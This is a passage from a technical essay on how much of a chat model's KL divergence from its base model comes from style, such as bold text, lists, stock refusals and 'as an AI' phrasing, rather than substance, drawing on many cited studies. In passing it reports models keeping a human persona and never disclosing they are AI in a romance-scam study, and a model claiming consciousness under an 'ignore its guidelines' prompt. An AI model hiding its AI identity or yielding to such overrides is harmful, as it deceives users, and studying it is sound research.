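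Six of the seven favored bold text, most of them overwhelmingly. Only three favored affirmative phrasing, so we can't assume that every familiar chatbot habit was rewarded.

Very little data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data without any lists, and it scored responses with lists higher 51% of the time. This rose to 77.5% after they added examples in which the response with a list won, which made up 0.7% of the data. Chat models trained with their reward models used more bold and lists. The increase was larger with methods that kept scoring the model's new responses during training, such as PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

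These reward models are old, but researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as separate biases to correct. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on pairs where people preferred one response even though the other was at least 30% longer and had at least as much Markdown. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that, between equally correct answers to math problems, an older reward model preferred the wordy one, while some state-of-the-art models penalized it.

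A preference for lists is less clearly a mistake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers with and without lists, then compared reward models' choices with people's. The reward models scored the structured answer higher 89.5% of the time, but their choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of cases. For vague answers and for jargon, they differed more than half the time. Training the reward models to resist lists raised the disagreement from 12.6% to 17.3%. Readers seem to like lists, and a step-by-step layout can make answers more accurate.

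### Whether a rewarded habit is a goal

A formatting habit that spread because it scored well is a product of optimization, even if the model has no goal that involves formatting. People sometimes argue that formatting shouldn't count as optimization because a model that writes bullets isn't trying to achieve anything, but this confuses how the habit arose with what goals the model has.

Under the standard RLHF objective, a preference of roughly two to one for structured responses can turn into a nearly universal habit. In the data behind the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, people chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. A reward model that learned only this preference would give structured responses an advantage of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. If β is 0.1, the model that maximizes the objective multiplies the odds of a structured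 response by exp(0.64/0.1), which is about 600. If the reference model used lists in 10% of its responses, the optimized model would use them in 98.5%, with a KL divergence of 2.2 nats. Actual training usually stops short of the maximum, and people presumably chose some of the structured responses for their better content.

Those 2.2 nats measure only optimization for the raters' taste in layout, just as the 10 nats in the earlier example measure only optimization for the greeting.

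A chat model can also acquire formatting habits without being rewarded for them. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-7B base model separately on responses from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. A classifier could tell the two fine-tuned models apart with 98.9% accuracy, so each had picked up distinctive habits from its teacher. If a teacher's formatting came from a reward model, the student's divergence partly reflects optimization during the teacher's training.

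A model that pursued formatting for its own sake should resist giving it up, but the models in Freeburg's study dropped Markdown almost entirely after a two-sentence request. This doesn't rule out a model that pursues approval, because such a model would also drop its lists when the user asked for prose. The em dashes that GPT-4.1 kept using after an explicit ban are harder to explain as approval-seeking, because they went against the user's instruction. They also had no obvious benefit for the model, so they look much more like a habit than a strategy.

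## Stock refusals and "as an AI" statements

Refusals are harder to classify than bullet points because "I cannot help with that" is both a fixed phrase and the outcome of the conversation. "As an AI language model" is a cliché, but it can also tell users something they need to know. In both cases, part of the divergence comes from what the model conveys and part from the words it uses, and the size of each part depends on which is measured first.

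### The decision and the phrase

Suppose a chat model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, and 96% of its refusals contain "I cannot". Its base model refuses 30% of the time and uses the phrase in 10% of its refusals. Neither model uses the phrase in responses that aren't refusals.

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses with "I cannot" | 3% | 91.2% |
| Refuses in other words | 27% | 3.8% |
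| Complies | 70% | 5% |

The total divergence is 2.91 nats. If the decision comes first, it contributes

0.95 ln(0.95/0.3) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.7) = 0.96 nats,

which leaves 1.94 nats, or 67%, for the wording. If the phrase comes first, it contributes 2.90 nats, and the decision adds less than 0.005.

The second split attributes 99.8% of the divergence to boilerplate. The arithmetic is correct, but the phrase appears only in refusals, so seeing it is enough to know that the model refused. Counting the phrase first therefore attributes nearly all of the change in behavior to the phrase.

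Even the 67% share for wording depends partly on how often the chat model refuses. If the chat model had adopted the phrase but still refused only 30% of the time, the divergence would be 0.61 nats. If it had learned to refuse 95% of the time in the base model's words, the divergence would be 0.96 nats. Together, the two changes add 1.33 nats to the sum of these figures, because a model that refuses more often also uses the phrase more often. Most of the divergence can therefore be in the wording even when a model has gone from usually complying to almost never complying.

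These figures apply to a single harmful request. If such requests make up 2% of the prompts and refusals add no divergence on the rest, they raise the average by 0.06 nats. If harmful requests make up 20%, as in Lin and colleagues' prompts, refusals add 0.58 nats. The contribution of refusals to a published average therefore depends heavily on the share of harmful requests in the prompts.

### Beyond the opening words

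Early chat models began their refusals with very few distinct phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two such models on 330 harmful requests in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The divergence such an opening adds depends on how often the base model uses it. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it would be 2.1 nats if the base model used one of the same two openings 10% of the time, 4.3 nats at 1% and 6.5 nats at 0.1%. These figures count the phrase before the decision to refuse, so they include much of the divergence due to that decision.

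Qi and colleagues also plotted the KL divergence between each chat model and its base at every token position, and found it much higher in the first few tokens than later. However, they computed it on harmful answers that a GPT-3.5 model had written, not on the chat models' refusals. Only the first token's value is independent of the GPT-3.5 text, so only that value is a term in the KL divergence over the chat model's own responses. The later values can't show how divergence is distributed within a refusal, although refusals that relied on their first few words did prove fragile.

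One of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals ran to 325 tokens. In a refusal that long, the tokens after the opening could add up to more KL divergence than the opening itself, even if the divergence per token is low.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, on harmful requests from the same benchmark. The divergence between its chat and base versions fell from about 1.8 per token early in the response to about 0.5 later. Gemma 2 2B had similar values on ordinary user requests, so a high divergence near the start is not specific to refusals. As with Gemma, most of the total for a long response would come from later tokens, but in a refusal of one short sentence the opening is most of the response.

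Bach and colleagues also looked for tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the chat model did. On harmful requests, these were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. The first few positions had about 45 such tokens in harmful contexts and 30 in ordinary ones, while later positions had about 35 and 25. The researchers conclude that safety training only partly changes a model's general writing habits, so the base model's habits persist, especially late in the response.

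The definition doesn't fully support this interpretation. Probabilities sum to one, so whenever two distributions differ, each must favor some tokens, and there would be base-favored tokens after any amount of training. The chat model had also received ordinary chat training, which changes punctuation too. But the list does show that on harmful requests the two models differ in their use of commas and line breaks, as well as "sorry" and "cannot". A tally of refusal phrases would miss the differences in commas and line breaks.

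Such a tally would also miss some of the decision to refuse. In one case, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B was responding to an inappropriate request that involved translating a phrase into English. The divergence rose sharply partway through the response, at the word "you", where the base model gave a 99% probability to a quotation mark that would have introduced the translation. When the base model continued the text from the quotation mark, it translated the phrase 92% of the time, compared with 71% when it continued from "you".

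The ordinary pronoun "you" thus accounted for part of the refusal, but only part, since the base model still translated the phrase in most of its continuations. If the chat model gave "you" a probability of 90%, that position contributed at least 3.8 nats to the KL divergence, because the base model gave it at most 1%.

Some forms of safety training spread the divergence over more of the response. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. After DPO, the divergence from the starting model was mostly in the first few tokens. Methods based on supervised fine-tuning produced a larger divergence, spread more evenly across token positions. The method with the largest divergence also gave the most robust refusals to harmful requests.

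The additional nats in that comparison went with a real change in behavior, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them as boilerplate because they occurred in refusals. The reverse inference is also unsafe, because a model that learned to add a long standard apology to every refusal would show deep divergence too. (Zhao and colleagues computed the divergence on training data, so their curves are not an exact breakdown of the KL divergence either.)

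### Base models that already refuse

The 30% refusal rate in the first example is realistic, even for a model that has only learned to predict text. According to *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), the base versions of three recent models refused 97.5% (Qwen), 47.5% (LLaMA) and 29.5% (Ministral) of 200 harmful requests.

If a base model refuses a request with probability q, and the chat model refuses it more often, the decision to refuse contributes at most ln(1/q) nats to the KL divergence. For the three rates, this limit is 0.03, 0.74 and 1.22 nats. For a base model like Qwen's, nearly all of the divergence on a typical harmful request would have to come from something other than the decision to refuse.

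These limits assume that the base model is equally likely to refuse every request. Suppose instead that it refuses half of the requests 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Its average refusal rate is 50%, which would give a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for a chat model that always refuses. The actual divergence would average 2.3 nats. The average refusal rate is not enough to calculate how much the decision to refuse contributes to the divergence.

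One explanation for these refusals is that the base models learned from chatbot text in their pretraining data. That can't be the whole explanation. LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates the release of ChatGPT, still refused about half of the harmful requests in a 2024 test. It tended to do so in short, blunt statements, whereas Vicuna, a chat model trained from it, gave long moral explanations. In this pair, much of the tendency to refuse was there before chat training, and the familiar wording came later. (The base model's answers were often muddled in general, so some of its refusals may have been accidental.)

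Developers can also deliberately teach safety during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tests two versions of a method that adds regular safety reflections to the pretraining data. On a test of harmful completions, the success rate of attacks on the base model fell from 9.89% to 2.92% with one version and to 1.01% with the other, before any supervised fine-tuning.

Using such a base model as the reference would probably reduce the divergence on harmful requests, even if the final chat model refused just as often. The model would still have been trained to refuse, but in a stage that the comparison leaves out. A smaller divergence from a recent base model is therefore weak evidence that the chat model's developers put less effort into refusals.

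### The reason for refusing

Many refusals also give a reason, which adds information beyond the decision to refuse. After "I cannot", a model may say that the answer would be dangerous or that it doesn't know the answer. The user can act on this difference, for example by looking for a better source if the model doesn't know.

Experiments on chat models' activations suggest that the reason a model gives for refusing can change while its decision to refuse stays much the same. Researchers take the difference between a model's average activations on two kinds of prompt, called a *direction*, and add it to the activations while the model responds. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds separate directions for refusing out of ignorance and refusing for safety. Adding either one generally makes refusals more common, but the rationale the model gives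 depends on which one is added.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues studied eleven kinds of refusal and related behavior, including responses to incomplete questions and to requests that treat the model as human. The corresponding directions were clearly different, but adding any of them raised the rate of refusal in much the same way, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The main difference was in how the model refused. It might cite a policy, ask for missing information or gently deflect the question. (Other tests in the study showed that the non-safety refusals also rely on mechanisms of their own, so the decision is not a single switch either.)

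Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tried to hold the decision to refuse fixed. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 9B ten questions about itself that it already declined to answer, such as requests for its safety guidelines, and added the direction for harmful content. Words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 when they added random directions of the same size. The model normally responded to a request for its guidelines by introducing itself as Gemma, an AI assistant, but with the harmful-content direction added, it said it couldn't provide information that might harm others.

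By the formula for word frequencies given earlier, this change in vocabulary adds about 6.7 nats of divergence per 100 tokens, or about 3.4 nats for a 50-token response, a typical length in the experiment. That is more than three times what the decision whether to refuse contributed in the first example, where the refusal rate tripled. The true figure is probably lower, because words such as "harmful" and "illegal" tend to occur together. Still, a change in vocabulary alone can evidently produce more divergence than a large change in how often a model refuses.

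The decision was not perfectly fixed in this experiment. The refusal rate stayed above 80%, but that figure includes polite deflections, so it would not reveal a change from deflecting a question to refusing outright. The answer about the guidelines seems to have changed in this way.

In a related test, the researchers asked the model 50 harmless questions while strengthening its internal features linked either to harmful content or to questions about the model itself. Strengthening the harmful-content features caused eight refusals, and strengthening the self-related features caused seven. Asked about learning Spanish, the model warned in the first case that learning a language was "potentially dangerous", and explained in the second that a language model can't personally learn anything. Both answers would count as refusals, although the first makes a false claim about language learning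 and the second makes a roughly true claim about the model.

Using a crosscoder, Minder and colleagues also found several refusal latents in the chat model that responded to different triggers. These studies show that the decision to refuse, the reason and the wording can vary separately, but none of them measured the KL divergence from a base model, so they don't show how much of it each accounts for.

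### The fact and the phrase in identity statements

A statement such as "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings" also combines information with a stock phrase. Suppose a user asks whether they are talking to a person, and the chat model discloses that it is an AI 98% of the time, using the words "as an AI" in half of those answers. The base model discloses 5% of the time and uses the phrase in a tenth of those answers. Neither model uses the phrase in answers that don't disclose. The total divergence is 3.34 nats, and the disclosure accounts for 85% of it if its contribution is calculated before the phrase's, but only 43% if it is calculated after.

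In this invented example, unlike the refusal example, the wording accounts for the smaller part of the divergence when the substance is counted first, because the base model rarely produced any statement that it was an AI, however worded. When the same phrase comes before a recipe ("As an AI, I can't taste food, but..."), nobody has asked whether the model is an AI, so it is reasonable to count the phrase as a habit.

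*Disclosure By Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It specifies how models should respond to direct questions such as "Are you an AI?", while allowing for role-play and for conversations where the question doesn't come up. The standard is whether the user learns that they are talking to an AI, so a plain "Yes" would meet it without any stock phrase.

Chat models don't reliably disclose that they are AIs. *RealityTest* (2026) directly asked 17 text models and 6 speech models whether they were AIs and found that disclosure rates varied widely. The language of the conversation explained only 1–3% of the variation. The wording of the question mattered more. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which disclosed most often, did so less than half the time for a substantial share of the phrasings.

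A deployer's instructions can completely stop a model from disclosing that it is an AI. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona. They then gave each model five questions or challenges about being an AI, 20 times each, and none of the 300 answers disclosed it. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) found that models given a professional role disclosed inconsistently. Explicit permission to disclose raised the rate substantially, but it stayed below the average for models without a role.

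The divergence from identity statements therefore depends on the whole prompt, including any instructions the user can't see. It can be close to zero when the prompt assigns a human persona. If the base model would say it is an AI 1% of the time under the same instructions and the chat model never does, the difference adds only 0.01 nats, even though the failure to disclose may be the most important feature of the response for the user.

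### Which stage adds the phrase

The most detailed measurements of identity statements come from Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, who followed an open model, OLMo 2 1B, from pretraining through each stage of chat training. The test used ten questions about inner life, such as whether the model is conscious. Each appeared in five framings, including a plain question and a story about a chatbot, and the model responded 25 times to each combination. The table shows the percentage of responses in which the model referred to itself as an AI:

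| Stage | With chat template | Without chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | not applicable | 1.8 |
| After SFT | 31.1 | 7.1 |
| After DPO | 33.5 | 5.5 |
| Final chat model | 33.8 | 5.2 |

The increase from 1.8% to 33.8% implies a divergence of at least 0.73 nats on these prompts. Without the chat template, the chat model's figure is 5.2%, which implies a divergence of at least only 0.02 nats. Both are lower bounds because they use averages over all the prompts and only one feature of the responses. The drop is another sign that a chat model behaves more like its base model without the template.

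SFT caused almost all of the increase. DPO barely changed how often the model called itself an AI, but on questions without any special framing, it cut the share of answers that asserted consciousness or other inner states from 25.2% to 12.4%. Here too, the change in what the model asserts adds far less divergence than the self-description it adopted during SFT, about 0.05 nats compared with 0.64 at these average rates.

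The stock phrase does not make the base model behave fully like an assistant. Šekrst prompted each version of the model with "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. The base model assigned 96% to "access" and 0.1% to "feelings". The final chat model assigned them 25% and 21%, with most of the rest going to other candidates. Among the six words, the divergence at that position is at least 2.2 nats. A larger base model might have continued the phrase more like an assistant.

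Using the phrase also doesn't mean that the model has a stable description of itself. The final chat model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when a prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. Asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river or a jog in the park. Šekrst argues that neither the denials nor the claims are evidence about consciousness, since training on text explains both. Because the model's identity statements depend on the kind of prompt, KL measured on one kind can't represent the others.

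### Chatbot text in pretraining data

If base models read enough chatbot transcripts, they should produce "as an AI" more often, and the measured divergence should fall without any change in the chat models. Šekrst counted the phrase and its relatives in two pretraining collections and in the data for two stages of chat training. The Pile dates from before chatbot transcripts were common, while Dolma contains some. The figures are occurrences per billion tokens:

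| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | SFT data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |

"As an AI language model" is about 9,500 times as frequent in the SFT data as in Dolma. (Its density in the preference data doesn't show that raters liked it, because such data includes rejected responses.)

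As with "delve into", a rare phrase adds little divergence on average, even if chat models use it far more often than base models. The identity phrase appears only once in about 375,000 tokens even in the SFT data. If a base model used it at Dolma's rate and a chat model used it at the SFT data's rate, it would add about 0.007 nats to a 300-token response. Identity phrases can matter on prompts that call for them, but at these rates they explain almost none of the divergence on a typical request.

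OLMo's base model did not learn the stock denial from Dolma's chatbot text, although Šekrst had expected it to. Over four trillion tokens of pretraining, the probability of "feelings" after "As an AI language model, I don't have" stayed very low. At one billion tokens, the model referred to itself as an AI in none of its responses. From 147 billion tokens onward, the share of responses that did so fluctuated between about 0.5% and 3.6% without growing. Across pretraining, 74% of these self-references came in continuations of a story about a chatbot, so the base model had mainly learned to write such a character.

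Pythia 410M, a base model trained on the Pile, produced apparent self-references in only 0.15% of its responses, and Šekrst judged all of them accidental. If OLMo's base model had produced them at that rate instead of 1.8%, the lower bound on the divergence for its chat version would have been 1.56 nats instead of 0.73. Newer pretraining data may therefore have reduced the divergence on such prompts by about half. But the two models also differ in size, design and amount of training, and the Pythia figure pools checkpoints from throughout its training, so the difference can't be attributed to chatbot text alone.

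Current pretraining data probably contains much more AI-written text than Dolma does. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Most of that text probably doesn't mention its origin, since people who publish an AI-written article have good reason to delete "as an AI language model". Base models may therefore learn more from it about chat models' prose and layout than about their AI-identity statements.

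No one appears to have published counts of how often the largest current chat models and their base versions use "as an AI" phrases on the same ordinary requests. Disclosure studies record whether a model reveals that it is an AI, not which words it uses, and Šekrst's figures come from a model with about one billion parameters answering unusual questions. Researchers have published refusal rates for base and chat models on the same harmful requests, but apparently have not measured how much of the divergence comes from the decision to refuse, the reason given and the wording.

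## How much divergence remains when style is supplied another way

A tally of greetings, bullets and refusal phrases misses the habits that nobody thought to list. Another approach is to give the base model the chat model's whole style by some simple method, such as a prompt with a few example answers, and then measure the KL divergence again. The base model with this style added is a *style-matched reference*, and the divergence that remains is the *residual divergence*. But every simple method of supplying style seems to supply something else too.

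### What the residual measures

Write R for the style-matched reference. Both divergences average over the same chat-model responses, so the amount that R removes is

KL(P||Q) − KL(P||R) = E [ln (R(y)/Q(y))].

The only extra work is scoring each response with R. The result is negative if R predicts the chat model's responses worse than the plain base model does. This could happen if every example in a prompt began with "Hello!" while the chat model preferred "Certainly".

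Ideally, R would use each style exactly as often as the chat model does and otherwise write what the base model would write in that style. The residual would then equal the content part of the split by feature, with style counted first. It would also have the same drawback as that split, because any improvement in substance that comes with a style would be counted as style.

A real reference can match the chat model's style only partly, which raises the residual, and also become better at the task, which lowers it. Suppose the chat model opens with "Certainly" 90% of the time and picks the right method 95% of the time, while the base model picks that method half the time. A reference that matched only the style, and did so perfectly, would leave the 0.49 nats that come from the method. If a prompt instead raises the base model's use of "Certainly" only to 50%, but also raises its rate of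 picking the right method to 80%, the opening still contributes 0.37 nats and the method 0.09. The residual of 0.46 is close to 0.49 only because the two errors almost cancel, and most of it now comes from the opening. A residual is therefore hard to interpret without checking how well the reference matches the style and whether it has become better at the task.

### Example prompts

After their token census, Lin and colleagues built a prompt called URIAL that makes a base model answer like an assistant. Its 1,011 tokens contain a general instruction and three questions with answers. The answers open warmly, use numbered points where they suit the question, and close with a friendly summary.

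The prompt also contains more than style. Its instruction, adapted from Llama 2's system prompt, calls for honest and harmless answers and allows refusals. One example question is about the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer declines and offers advice instead. With this prompt, the safety score of Llama-2-7B rose from 1.57 to 4.29 out of 5, so the base model had learned from the prompt when to refuse as well as how to phrase a refusal.

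On Lin and colleagues' own test, Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a plain prompt, 4.33 with URIAL and 4.47 after chat training. Two stronger base models with URIAL scored higher than their chat versions. But a base model can score well and still differ in style from its chat version. With URIAL, Llama-2-70B averaged 171 words per answer, while its chat version averaged 258.

Later tests were less favorable. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared more models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10:

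| Model | Base model with URIAL | Official chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 6.50 | 8.99 |

Some of the gap comes from the second turn, which the prompt's examples don't cover. GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second. The gap also depends on the task. For Llama-3-8B, it was 1.0 points on humanities questions and 3.9 on extracting information from a text. These models are old now, but the pattern suggests that a prompted base model matches a chat model less well when the chat training taught more than style.

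To test what the examples contribute, Zhao and colleagues also paired each question in the prompt with an answer to a different question of the same kind, which kept the style suitable but made the content wrong. The first-turn score was then no better than with no examples (6.24 against 6.52 for Mistral 7B, and 6.26 against 6.25 for Llama 3.1 8B). This doesn't show that style alone is useless, because the answers without any questions worked almost as well as the full prompt, scoring 6.94 and 6.83. The mismatched pairs probably did harm by demonstrating that an answer needn't address its question.

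*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) found that the URIAL prompt made the base version of OLMo 7B treat harmless questions as unsafe and refuse them, and often made a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model end its answer immediately. Either behavior could leave the prompted model further from the chat model than the unprompted base model was.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) reports the closest imitation so far. Prompting the base Llama-2-7B with the chat model's answers to other questions brought its responses closer to the chat model's than human-written examples did. The best prompt also included a summary of the answer to be imitated. With that prompt, on one set of open-ended questions, the closest of five responses shared 33% of its distinct word stems with the chat model's answer, compared with an average of 34% between two answers by the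 chat model itself.

That result looks stronger than it is because it compares the best of five attempts with an average. The summary is a bigger problem for a KL measurement because it reveals the response's content. If R is given a summary of each response before predicting it, the average log ratio falls by the entropy of the summary and can become negative. Examples from the chat model avoid this problem if they answer unrelated questions.

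### How far a prompt reaches into the response

Nobody appears to have published the KL divergence of a chat model from its own base model prompted with examples. The nearest measurement is in an appendix by Zhao and colleagues. They compared the next-token predictions of the plain Mistral 7B base model with those of three variants: the same model with the URIAL prompt, a version fine-tuned on 3 examples, and a version fine-tuned on 4,000. The comparison used 25 instructions with answers written by a stronger model.

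The prompt changed the predictions substantially only for the first few tokens, after which the KL fell to about zero. Fine-tuning on even three examples changed them more, and the difference persisted through the response. Consistent with these results, *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) compared a base model's predictions with and without examples and found large shifts at the first words of the question and at the separators between parts of the prompt.

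A prompt that barely changes the base model's later predictions can't do much to reduce the chat model's divergence from them. In Gemma 2 2B, the second to tenth tokens accounted for about 15 of roughly 145 nats in a 300-token response. If prompts work on Gemma as they do on Mistral, even a perfect imitation of the opening would leave well over 100 nats. This is a rough extrapolation from one model to another, and an "approximately zero" effect per token could still be noticeable in total, since 0.02 nats per token adds up to 6 nats over 300 tokens.

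By the middle of a response, the base model has plenty of chat-style text in its context even without the examples, so the examples add little. The remaining divergence could come from better answers, but it could also come from habits that a base model doesn't pick up from context, or from greater confidence in the same words.

### Words from a smaller chat model

Fei and colleagues supplied the style during generation. A large base model writes the answer, but whenever the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4, a much smaller chat model supplies the next word. For example, the chat model might begin with "Sure," and later add "So, let's", and the base model then works through the problem step by step.

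The method relies on base models being unsure where chat training matters. When Fei and colleagues compared Llama-2-70B with its chat version on arithmetic problems, the base model's top probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the shifted ones. In most tests, the small chat model supplied about a tenth of the tokens, largely formatting and transition words. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks, in percent:

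| Family | Large base model | Small chat model | The two combined | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The combination does better than either model alone, so the large base model must be contributing ability that the small chat model lacks. URIAL did much worse on these benchmarks (about 47% for Llama 2) but about as well on open-ended requests.

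However, the inserted words can affect content as well as style. An uncertain position can involve the choice of a greeting or a solution method, and the small chat model supplies the words in either case. With Llama 3, whose developers had put much more effort into mathematics and reasoning after pretraining, the small chat model solved 73.3% of the arithmetic problems alone but only 68.5% when combined with the large base model. The large chat model solved 82.8%. In that family, chat training had evidently added skills that the base model could not match with only a few inserted words.

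The combined model would be a workable reference, R, for measuring KL. At each position, R would be the base model's distribution if its top probability was above the threshold, and the small chat model's distribution otherwise. Fei and colleagues measured accuracy rather than KL, and the 80% of shifted positions that the method catches may not account for 80% of the KL. The method keeps the base model's distribution wherever the base model is confident, even if it confidently expects something the chat model never writes. Such positions are few, but they can contribute the most KL in the response.

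### A retrained output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, came closest to measuring the remaining divergence. A language model's last layer is linear and turns its final activations into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues trained only this layer of the Llama 2 base model, minimizing the KL divergence from the chat model's next-token predictions to those of the modified model. The training questions came from four benchmarks covering arithmetic (GSM8K), toxic language (ToxiGen), harmful requests (AdvBench) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

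Chen and colleagues then plotted KL by position for 100 test questions. The KL between the plain base model and the chat model was highest in about the first ten tokens. The retrained layer brought it close to zero there, but reduced it less at later positions. They conclude that chat training's effect at the start is mostly superficial, while later positions depend on something deeper. The near-zero KL at the start may be partly due to the choice of questions, since answers to arithmetic problems and harmful requests tend to open in only a few ways.

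The benchmark results also include URIAL and LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples for supervised fine-tuning:

| Model | Arithmetic, % correct | Toxicity score | Answers rated most harmful, % | Truthful and informative, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7 | 0.77 | 66 | 34 |
| 7B with URIAL | 4.9 | 0.00 | 7 | 41 |
| 7B with LIMA | 5.8 | 0.86 | 84 | 42 |
| 7B with retrained layer | 14.0 | 0.00 | 0 | 66 |
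| 7B chat | 23.0 | 0.00 | 0 | 68 |
| 13B base | 6.6 | 0.85 | 80 | 23 |
| 13B with URIAL | 17.7 | 0.00 | 5 | 50 |
| 13B with LIMA | 11.4 | 0.91 | 82 | 51 |
| 13B with retrained layer | 22.6 | 0.00 | 0 | 55 |
| 13B chat | 32.4 | 0.00 | 0 | 71 |

The retrained layer matched the chat model on toxicity and harmful requests. Across the 7B and 13B models combined, it recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in arithmetic and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. The truthfulness recovery was 94% for the 7B model and 67% for the 13B model, each based on only 100 test questions.

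The arithmetic figure doesn't hold for other models. By the same calculation, the layer recovered about 25% of the arithmetic gain for Mistral 7B and 38% for the Qwen model, although it still recovered about 74% of the truthfulness gain for both.

### Whether the layer learned only style

The 7B model's arithmetic accuracy rises from 3.7% to 14.0%, which is a large gain to attribute to style. Chen and colleagues argue that it is still style, because only the frozen layers relate the words in the context to one another.

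Their worked examples partly support this. Asked for the total price of some pastries, the plain base model added up the prices per dozen without multiplying by the number of dozens. With the retrained layer, it calculated the three subtotals correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694. In this and two other published examples, the layer changed words, punctuation and layout, but none of the figures in the calculations. However, a few of the changed words affect more than tone. In a problem about running, the layer replaced "find" with "multiply", which commits the model to a method.

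A transfer experiment is stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues used only the 7B pair to train a variant that adjusts a model's token scores directly, then applied it to the 13B base model. The 13B model's arithmetic accuracy rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, while the 7B model reached only 11.1% with the same adjustment. The adjustment can't have supplied the larger model's extra skill, so the 13B model must have had some ability that it wasn't using.

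However, "superficial" here describes where in the network the change occurs, not what it does. The final layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights, and it can learn to correct the ranking when the activations already favor the right number but the base model ranks another slightly higher. It had the chance to learn this because it was trained on the chat model's solutions to about a thousand problems from the same benchmark. URIAL had no such training, so its much smaller gain does not show that the layer merely captured style more completely. A model that stops answering harmful requests has also changed its behavior, even if only a few layers changed.

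A direct test would give the plain base model and the retrained one the same half-finished solution in the chat model's style, then compare the probabilities they assign to the correct next number. If the probabilities are equal, the improvement came from the solution's layout. If the retrained model's probability is higher, the layer also learned some arithmetic.

The residual may also contain style that a linear layer can't reproduce, such as using lists only where they are appropriate. So the 58% is best read as the share of Llama 2's arithmetic gain that changing the last layer can recover, not as style's share of that gain or as a share of the KL divergence.

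Changing more of the network doesn't necessarily leave less divergence. Minder and colleagues' Gemma hybrid took all its upper layers from the chat model, yet KL in the early tokens was only 38% lower than between the two complete models. Chen and colleagues' single layer reduced KL far more at the start of the response, presumably because they trained it for that purpose.

### An SFT model as the reference

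For many models, the most convenient style-matched reference is the checkpoint between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, because it already exists. Most KL figures from RLHF are measured against this checkpoint, so they show the divergence that remains after style is matched.

SFT data contain solutions, facts and refusals as well as conventions, so the checkpoint may have learned a good deal of substance. It may also have lost some, as Mistral 7B did in Chen and colleagues' tests, where fine-tuning on LIMA reduced its arithmetic accuracy from 22.4% to 1.4%. A reference that has become worse at arithmetic would inflate the residual on arithmetic problems. Preference training then often adds more bold text and lists, so some style also remains in the residual.

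To get a cleaner reference, one could have another model rewrite the base model's answers in the chat model's style, without correcting their mistakes, and then fine-tune on the rewritten answers. The content would then come from the base model, to the extent that the rewriting preserved it.

### Confidence as a third ingredient

A chat model can also diverge from its base by assigning more probability to the token the base model already ranks first. If it raises that token's probability from 60% to 95% and keeps the other tokens in the same proportions, the position contributes 0.33 nats, and a hundred such positions in a response contribute 33 nats.

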